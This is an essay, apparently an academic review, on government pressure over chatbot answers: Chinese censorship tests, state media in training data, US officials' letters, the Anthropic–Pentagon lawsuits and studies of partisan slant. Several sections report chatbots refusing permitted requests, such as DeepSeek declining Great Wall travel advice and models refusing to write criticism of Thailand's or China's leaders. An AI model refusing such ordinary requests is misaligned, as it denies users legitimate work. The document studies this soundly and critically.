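Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who wrote a doctoral thesis on Xi's worldview, argues in *On Xi Jinping* (2024) that Xi believes in his Marxist and nationalist ideas and that they shape policy rather than being slogans added afterwards. Xi has tightened the Party's hold over private business even though this has somewhat slowed economic growth, which suggests sincerity, although a leader might also accept slower growth just to stay in power.

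The case for control as the motive rests partly on what censors delete. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could delete them, then checked which ones disappeared. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they reported that harsh criticism of the government often survived. Censors concentrated on posts about events that could bring crowds together, whether the posts attacked or supported the government. Censors who were mainly defending a doctrine would have left the supportive posts alone. The phrase "capacity for social mobilization" in Article 17 reflects the same worry about crowds. However, the posts date from before Xi took office, and censorship has since become broader.

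Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) suggests that official ideology can discourage dissent even if nobody believes it. He surveyed Chinese university students and found that those who knew more of the government's political teaching were no more satisfied with the system. They were, however, more likely to think the government was strong enough to keep order, and less willing to join in dissent. On this account, a chatbot that recites the Party's line reminds users who is in charge. But Huang measured the effect on the audience, and officials may sincerely hope to persuade people even when they fail.

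Other scholars think the two motives are hard to separate because official doctrine combines them. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, in *Xi Jinping's Quest for Order* (2022), describes a concept of national security centred on protecting the political system. An official who accepts that doctrine can censor criticism of the Party and honestly believe he is protecting the public. This is close to Elster's account of how people come to see their interest as a principle, and it is the most plausible reading of documents that contain both motives.

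The reversal test could help to decide, but it is almost impossible to run in China because no rival party can hold power there. The constitution makes Communist Party leadership the defining feature of the country's socialism, and the eight smaller legal parties accept that leadership. Observers therefore can't check whether Communist officials would still defend the core socialist values if those values protected a different ruling party.

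A partial substitute is to look at how officials treat people who take socialism seriously but act without permission. In 2018 workers at Jasic Technology, a manufacturer in Shenzhen, tried to form a union, and students from university Marxist societies travelled there to support them. The police detained dozens of them. The detentions are evidence against the idea that officials put socialist doctrine ahead of Party control. Officials could reply that, in their version of socialism, workers organise through the Party. The test can't show whether they believe that or merely find it convenient.

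### Chinese chatbots on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They chose subjects the government was known to have censored on social media or Wikipedia, along with events from Human Rights Watch reports. They wrote the questions in June 2023, tested most of the models that year, and added DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

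When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, though BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the American models. One Chinese model said that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

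The censorship also affected harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. The 2025 standard lists geography among the subjects a model must not refuse, so a refusal like this would count against DeepSeek.

Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the difference. Their most suggestive evidence is that a version of ChatGLM from before the Interim Measures refused far less than the later Chinese models. But ChatGLM came out of a university, so its developers may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu also connected to the models directly, and users of the public apps may face further controls. In manual tests, Ernie Bot sometimes suggested a new topic and erased the whole conversation.

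The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. A ratio like that can come from low rates. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* put DeepSeek V3.1's rates on one set of questions at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese.

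CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology and so has a stake in the results. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced them as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This kind of test also depends on someone's judgment about which narratives are misleading. Pan and Xu's independent results make the direction of the finding credible, but the exact multiple is less trustworthy.

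CAISI has also published a result that helps a Chinese company. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, found that answers from Moonshot AI's model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. It called the model "relatively uncensored" in English, Spanish and Arabic, which CAISI would have had little reason to do if it wanted only to frighten foreign customers. CAISI had enlarged its question set by then, so these scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones.

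Other testers found that language made almost no difference. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false pro-Beijing claims and found that they behaved nearly identically in English and Mandarin. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin to more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The testers used different models and questions, and ten claims is a very small sample, so the disagreement with CAISI may mean only that developers censor in different ways.

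### State media in American chatbots

Chinese regulators have no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, yet those companies' models also give friendlier answers about the Chinese government when users ask in Chinese. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, trace this to training data. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public set of web text used to train models, for long passages that matched articles scripted by the Party's propaganda department or carried on its study app. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text.

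Developers don't publish the training data for commercial models, so the researchers gave the models the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases and asked them to finish each one. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases word for word, which is hard to explain unless the text was in their training data.

To test whether such text changes a model's opinions, Waight and colleagues gave additional training to Llama 2, a small open model. When asked about China in Chinese, a version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles answered more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. The original model called China an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy. This experiment is the study's strongest causal evidence because the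 researchers changed the training data themselves, but a small model originally trained on little Chinese may be unusually easy to influence.

They then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, judged the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. When another model judged the answers, it picked the Chinese version 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, more often than for smaller models from the same companies. Questions from real users produced the same pattern.

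The effect doesn't seem unique to China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to describe a government more favourably in the local language if the country's press was less free. This is only a correlation, and patriotic writing by ordinary people could explain some of it.

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that Beijing had tried to influence foreign chatbots. The Party wrote these articles for Chinese readers, so it gained an advantage from American companies without demanding anything of them. The researchers expect governments to notice this. State media have an edge because they seldom charge for access, while many independent publishers now use paywalls.

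### Refusals to criticise restrictive governments

The Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that Meta created to review its content decisions, tested whether ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI would help users criticise governments (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, July 2026). The testers asked in English, from an Australian internet address, for items such as protest flyers and satirical poems about ten governments and their leaders. Criticising the authorities is legally risky in five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and generally safe in the others (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

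The models refused an average of 14% of these requests when they concerned the permissive places and 34% when they concerned the restrictive ones. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. Thai and Chinese laws protecting those countries' leaders do not apply to a user in Brisbane.

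The Board could not determine the cause. It suggested that models may have absorbed a bias from their training data, or that companies may have weighed the legal and commercial risks of offending certain governments. The 34% average includes DeepSeek, so it is not the rate for American chatbots. Meta's models were among those tested, which gives the Board a possible conflict of interest, but the study's main finding does not single out Meta's competitors.

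### Training data or deliberate tuning

Pan and Xu's results are consistent with Chinese developers deliberately blocking certain subjects to comply with the rules. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If training data alone explained the censorship, language should have made a large difference, because a model draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about government regulations, though a technically weaker model, or one built for customers with different tastes, should have struggled with those too. The regulator's own reports of companies improving their filters also fit the explanation of deliberate blocking.

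Tuning is a less convincing explanation for the American models. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to make their products praise Xi in Chinese but not in English, and Waight and colleagues showed that state media can produce that difference in a small model. Neither explanation fully fits the Oversight Board's results. Its testers wrote in English, where Chinese state media should have less influence. The models were also refusing to write criticism, which looks more like caution by developers, who may have acted without any government's request.

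Kimi K2 responds very differently in Chinese and English, and the cause is unclear. Its developer may have used a lot of state media in training, or tuned the model mainly in the language that Chinese inspectors read. False answers are just as hard to interpret. A model that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist might have learned to mislead, or guessed because censors had removed nearly everything about him from the Chinese web.

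The distinction between bias from training data and bias from tuning is blurred, because Chinese rules make companies act on both. A developer that drops a data source because over 5% of it is forbidden material has made a deliberate political choice, but outsiders will see only a model that knows little about the subject. Comparing a model before and after post-training helps. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen began to favour China only after post-training, which suggests that tuning was responsible in at least one case. But this comparison can't show what the company removed before training began. Article 19 lets Chinese regulators demand that information but requires them to keep companies' secrets.

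## Officials' letters and a court's finding on motive

American officials have also demanded, usually by letter, to know how companies train their chatbots. Letters take little effort to send and are easy to publicise. They are good evidence of what an official wanted, because the official chose the questions, but they reveal less about the official's motive. A lawsuit can reveal more by forcing the government to hand over memos and emails. In one suit, a judge made a finding on why officials punished an AI company.

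### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

On 9 July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump poorly on antisemitism. MRC Free Speech America, a group that tracks what it regards as censorship by technology companies, had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on the subject. In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) wrote that three had put Trump last and one had refused to answer. He thought this disregarded objective facts, citing Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem, his signing of the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and his Jewish family members.

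The chatbots also cited facts. JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reported that they pointed to the word "shylock", an insult based on Shakespeare's Jewish moneylender, and to Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who once dined with Trump. Any ranking of this kind depends on how much weight someone gives the embassy compared with the dinner, so it isn't simply true or false. A chatbot that set out the facts on both sides and declined to rank anyone would have been easier to defend.

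Bailey argued that the companies advertise their chatbots as neutral, so a biased answer may deceive customers in breach of Missouri's consumer-protection law. Montana's attorney general had taken a similar approach in February 2024, when the Montana Department of Justice (2024) wrote to Google about Gemini under the state's consumer and human rights laws. Bailey asked Microsoft whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe they did so in practice. He also asked for all documents on suppressing particular inputs and on why the chatbot had ranked Trump unfavourably. He called this "voluntary compliance", but mentioned his enforcement powers and hinted that Microsoft might lose its federal immunity as a neutral publisher.

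A Democrat could have sent the first two questions unchanged. The last one protects only Trump, and Bailey complained of censorship "targeted at our President" in the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. He does badly on the reversal test because his office had sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts, and his letter to Microsoft described that pressure as unlawful, yet he then used his own office to press companies over their products' answers about a president. He could reply that false advertising isn't protected speech and that he had asked for documents, not a new ranking, but any company that wanted the inquiry to end would have known which answer to change.

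He was also careless with the facts. His letter to Microsoft said its chatbot, Copilot, was among the three that ranked Trump last, but his press release named the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025), which supported the inquiry, noted that the test had also covered Grok and DeepSeek, whose makers got no letter. If the press release was right, Copilot, like Grok and DeepSeek, had either refused to answer or ranked Trump above last place, yet Microsoft was the only one of the three makers asked to explain itself. An official worried mainly about accuracy would probably have checked which chatbots ranked Trump last before sending the letters.

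Bailey may still have been sincere. The Jerusalem Post described him as known for challenging what he saw as liberal bias, which suggests a settled belief, though doing so was also politically useful in a Republican state. Reason, a libertarian magazine with no obvious wish to help Democrats, accused him of harassing the companies. In September 2025 he left for a senior post at the FBI under Trump. Missouri does not appear to have announced a lawsuit, settlement or findings from the inquiry.

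### Congressional letters from both parties

Bailey complained that chatbot makers had not restrained their products enough. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had raised the opposite concern, asking 16 technology companies whether the Biden administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* called the two claims logically opposite. It described Jordan's demands as subpoenas, although he began with letters requesting documents.

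The 16 companies Jordan wrote to had all signed Biden's voluntary AI safety commitments. Musk's xAI had not, which could explain why he didn't write to it, though the omission looks like favouritism towards an ally of the president. Jordan had also been investigating this subject since before Trump returned to office. His response to the Trump White House is harder to defend. It began using federal contracts to influence chatbots' answers in July, and Jordan does not appear to have demanded its communications with AI companies. In September 2025 Google told his committee that Biden officials had pressed it about Covid-19 posts that broke none of its rules, which supported his suspicions about social media but did not concern chatbots.

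Democrats also wrote letters. In July 2025 Senator Edward Markey urged the heads of several large AI companies to resist Trump's neutrality order, arguing that it used government power to change what their chatbots said. The order remained in force. Democrats would gain if companies refused to adjust their products to suit Republicans. Markey was also less protective of companies' independence when he disliked what they published. At a Senate hearing in October 2020, he told the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter that their problem was leaving up too many dangerous posts, not taking down too many. He could fairly say that a senator's criticism differs from a condition in a federal contract, but Bailey could make much the same defence of a letter that asked only for documents.

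Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September 2025 to question a Pentagon contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. She raised Grok's antisemitic posts and asked whether Musk had benefited improperly from his role in government. Her concern had a sound basis, because the Pentagon had announced the contract within a week of Grok's praise for Hitler. Raising it also suited her party, because Musk had been Trump's largest donor. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received similar contracts, but her letter was about xAI. A fair test of her motive would need an equally embarrassing failure by a company friendly to Democrats, and none of those three had had one at the time. Later that month GSA agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each, and in December the Pentagon announced it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform.

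Both parties therefore include politicians who object to official pressure on speech and politicians who apply it, and some do both. The Republican demands went further in one respect, because Bailey had the power to sue the companies he wrote to. Markey and Warren were more restrained partly because they were in the minority party and could do little except publish their letters.

### How American courts look for the real reason

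Courts have rules for deciding cases in which an official had more than one motive. The leading case is *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio teacher, Fred Doyle, told a radio station about his school's dress code for teachers, and the school board later declined to rehire him. The board cited both the call and obscene gestures he had made at pupils.

The Supreme Court required Doyle to show first that his speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. If he succeeded, the board could still win by proving that it would have let him go anyway. The justices did not want a bad teacher to become impossible to dismiss just because he had criticised his school.

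The court asks what the official would have done if the person had said nothing, so it doesn't have to decide which motive was stronger. An official who hated the speech can still win if a lawful reason would have led to the same decision. The government must show that it *would* have acted anyway, not just that it lawfully *could* have.

Separately, the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires them to give their genuine reasons rather than a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation appeared contrived. A court can find an explanation contrived without identifying the real reason.

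For both questions, judges look at what officials said at the time, how soon they acted after the speech, and whether they skipped normal procedures or later changed their explanation. They also ask whether officials behaved as if they believed the stated reason, and whether the penalty went further than that reason required. Hostile words alone may not be enough. In a 2026 case brought by a federal employees' union, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found hostile remarks in talking points that accompanied a presidential order. It still sided with the government because it concluded that the president would have issued the order without any hostility.

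### Anthropic's suit against the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, was about limits on military use, not slanted answers, although Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed.

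American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the month of the neutrality order, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

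Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. A formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures later that month.

On 27 August Lin ruled, without a trial, that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. She relied partly on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in the four-page memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

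Lin also relied on what officials did. The two restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the government gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it. Nobody recorded what milder measures the department had considered. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought that officials who feared sabotage would not have written this or threatened to force the company to keep supplying its model.

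The government's explanation also changed. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future updates. Lin found retaliation, and also found that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

The government had serious arguments that Anthropic's speech was not the problem. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without being punished, and that officials acted only after the company refused the contract term. It argued that they would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently, and it cited the continued negotiations as further evidence. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports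 that at a July hearing, government lawyers described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", which would make hidden changes hard to detect. After the ruling, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

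Lin decided the *Mt. Healthy* question against the government, concluding that officials had pursued a contract in private while punishing Anthropic in public, and that the public criticism explained the punishment. Her conclusion is most convincing for the broadest measures. A refused military contract gives the Pentagon an obvious reason to buy another model, but it does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a defence supplier could not use it for unrelated work. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the ban on suppliers' unrelated use.

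Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled against it on all claims against agencies that had not acted, and on some claims involving agencies that had taken only interim steps, such as NASA and the Department of Commerce. She confirmed that the Pentagon may choose another vendor. She did not decide whether officials had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, because her finding of retaliation was enough.

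### A second court and a different answer

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review that designation, and in April it declined to suspend it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced the order, in which the judges already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

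Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its advocacy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He thought officials could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could build its restrictions into a model through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

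The disagreement is partly due to the wording of the two laws. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 law covers "any person" who manipulates a product, and that the majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
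| Measures reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the first designation | The second designation |
| Main reason the judges found | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Outcome | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Further review | Government's appeal of the March injunction paused until the D.C. Circuit ruled | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

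Lin thought the officials were punishing criticism, while Katsas thought they were responding to a refusal. The laws don't explain this disagreement, since the same officials made both designations in the same week. The judges also disagreed about the technical risk. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not access or change a deployed model, while Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic might train into a model before deployment. A more plausible risk makes it easier to believe that the officials would have acted even if Amodei had kept quiet.

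Anthropic argued in its rehearing petition that there was "straightforward evidence" of retaliation (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

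### What the case says about the neutrality order

Even if Lin's finding stands, it covers only a few measures taken over several days in 2026, based on the record before her. She did not decide whether Trump was sincere when he signed the neutrality order seven months earlier. The government relied on supply-chain law, not that order, and nobody asked her to examine Claude's political answers. An administration can believe in neutral chatbots and still retaliate against a critic. The Pentagon's $200 million agreement also suggests that officials' dislike of Anthropic's politics was not enough by itself to make them drop its product.

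The case is more relevant to how officials might enforce the order. On the day of Trump's post, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform and announced that it stood with the president against attempts to "politicize" national security work. One week later, it published its first draft of the neutrality clause, including the ban on refusing government requests because of a vendor's own policies. The timing suggests the dispute influenced that ban, although GSA may have started drafting earlier. A vendor that loses a contract over "ideological" answers could bring the same kind of retaliation claim as Anthropic, but it would have to show that officials were punishing its speech. The government could reply that it would have rejected the chatbot's answers anyway.

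## Measured slant in chatbots, and who does the measuring

A government that rejects a chatbot's answers as ideological has a better defence if the answers are slanted. Conservatives who complain that chatbots lean left gain if developers respond, but their complaint can still be true. Most tests find that chatbots lean left when Americans ask them political questions in English, though the measured size of the lean varies. The same OpenAI model gave purely left-leaning arguments in 80% or 16% of its answers, depending on how the tester asked.

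### What Democrats and Republicans saw

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They removed the models' names and asked 10,007 ordinary Americans to compare the answers for partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports the results of the 180,126 judgements. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

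On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left, according to Stanford's business school. Republicans saw a stronger left lean than Democrats did. They saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a left lean in those of seven.

The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of this study, because Democrats had no partisan reason to say that the answers favoured their side. If only Republicans had noticed a lean, their own politics might have explained it. The agreement between the two parties doesn't show that the answers were wrong or that any company intended the lean.

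The researchers also gave the models a short instruction to be neutral. People, especially Republicans, then saw less slant. So at least part of the slant came from default settings, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

The Washington Post put the same questions to newer models in June 2026 (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper used the models' application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections that software developers use, and told the models to answer in no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

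OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports left-only shares of 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, but OpenAI's model did worst, so this conflict of interest gives little reason to doubt the result.

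The Post also tested Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing network Gab, which says it built Arya on Christian values and conservative principles. Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. If a company that openly wants a conservative chatbot can end up with one that leans left, a chatbot's left-leaning answers are poor evidence that its maker wanted them.

OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context than the Post's test allowed. Companies would be expected to defend their products, but *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* supports Anthropic's objection. This replication removed the Post's restrictions one at a time. The table gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

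| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A model limited to 30 words will often have to choose a side, so its answers look more one-sided than the ones users normally get. Answers this short can still show which way a model leans, because a model with no lean should choose the right about as often as the left. GPT-5.5 almost never chose the right.

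That inference depends on the questions being fair, and some weren't. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post counted "no" as the left-leaning answer, although few Republicans would say yes. Another asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", wording that strongly favors one answer. The replication's last step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats backed the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans backed the right-leaning one. That rule is reasonable, but the 30% cut-off is also a judgment call, and a different one would have given a different result.

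Westwood and his colleagues wrote these questions, so the objection applies to their study too. It weakens the study less because participants decided for themselves whether an answer favoured a party, and they did not have to treat opposition to conquest as left-wing.

The replication's author suspects that the word "essay" in the Post's instruction "Do not give the essay a title" made the models more likely to argue for one side, but the differences between wordings were within the margin of error.

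An answer can mention both sides and still prefer one. Under the replication's stricter standard, about 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with about 30% of Claude's. The replication's author had no wish to find such a lean, because he or she thinks the Post's article contributed to a false narrative promoted by Trump. It therefore seems that GPT-5.5 leaned left, usually moderately, and that the 80% figure greatly exaggerated how often the model left out the other side.

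Several causes could produce such a lean without anyone planning it. Companies sell the same model worldwide, and government-funded health care, a left-wing cause in the United States, has conservative supporters in many other countries. On subjects such as tariffs, a model that follows expert opinion will currently disagree with the Republican leadership. The replication's author also cites research by Fulay and colleagues, who found that training a model's scoring system only to prefer truthful statements tended to give it a modest left lean. Most of these explanations are informed guesswork, but the American order bans only judgements that a developer encodes intentionally, so a vendor could use any of them in its defence.

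### Forcing a choice between candidates

On 21 October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in congressional and governors' races. It let the models search the web but gave them less freedom than the Post had, telling them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides". IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reported that GPT chose Democrats 97% of the time.

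Those percentages exclude the model's refusals. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) went through Convovo's public data, which covers 479 races with three attempts at each.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Someone else | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT chose Democrats in about 75% of all its answers, while Grok chose Republicans in about 66% of its answers.

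A forced choice shows how consistent a preference is, which readers can easily mistake for how strong it is. Suppose a model rates the Democrat very slightly higher in every race. If it has to name one candidate, it names the Democrat every time and scores 100%. In a free answer, it might describe both candidates so similarly that a reader would notice no preference. GPT's 97% could therefore reflect either a mild lean or a strong one.

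The two models also seem to have reached their choices differently. Grok often cited conservative sources, including a Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of the campaign group Turning Point Action in 23%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT tended to look up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and Grok their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

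Parikh then turned off web search in 30 of the races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican. Grok refused in 27 races and chose a Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds. In a larger run, Grok refused all three attempts in 441 of 479 races, which fits this conclusion. But Convovo removed search and listed the candidates at the same time, so the refusals may be partly due to the new wording.

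Every request to Grok also included hidden text, about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) long, that Convovo could neither read nor remove. It might have been harmless instructions for using the search tool. But given Musk's earlier changes to Grok, an outsider would want to see it before blaming the search results alone.

Search results can affect which party a chatbot recommends even when nobody seems to have tuned the model to do so. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models the profiles of imaginary Japanese voters. When the voters had left-leaning views, all five models favoured the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held identical positions on the relevant issues. The researchers traced this to the sources the models could find. A party could presumably gain recommendations by publishing more pages that chatbots can read, without demanding anything from a developer.

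### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

The ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to name a candidate when Convovo asked them the same question. OpenAI said a test of its API therefore didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the apps' safeguards. Most people probably don't try, and a study of the app supports OpenAI's claim.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, a browser extension sent political questions to ChatGPT through the participants' own accounts. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

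The researchers also tested whether ChatGPT slants its answers to suit the user, since it can remember earlier conversations. They asked each question twice with this memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT words its answers differently every time, so the two answers with memory off would show how much slant varies by chance. Only a larger difference between memory on and memory off would count as personalisation. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which setting had produced it.

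Personalising answers by turning memory on moved them slightly towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. With memory on, 19% of answers were at least a point closer to the user's party, but 14% were at least a point further away. The clearest sign of a shift that did not depend on the AI judges was that ChatGPT named the Republican candidate first in 48% of answers to Democratic users with memory on, compared with 56% with memory off.

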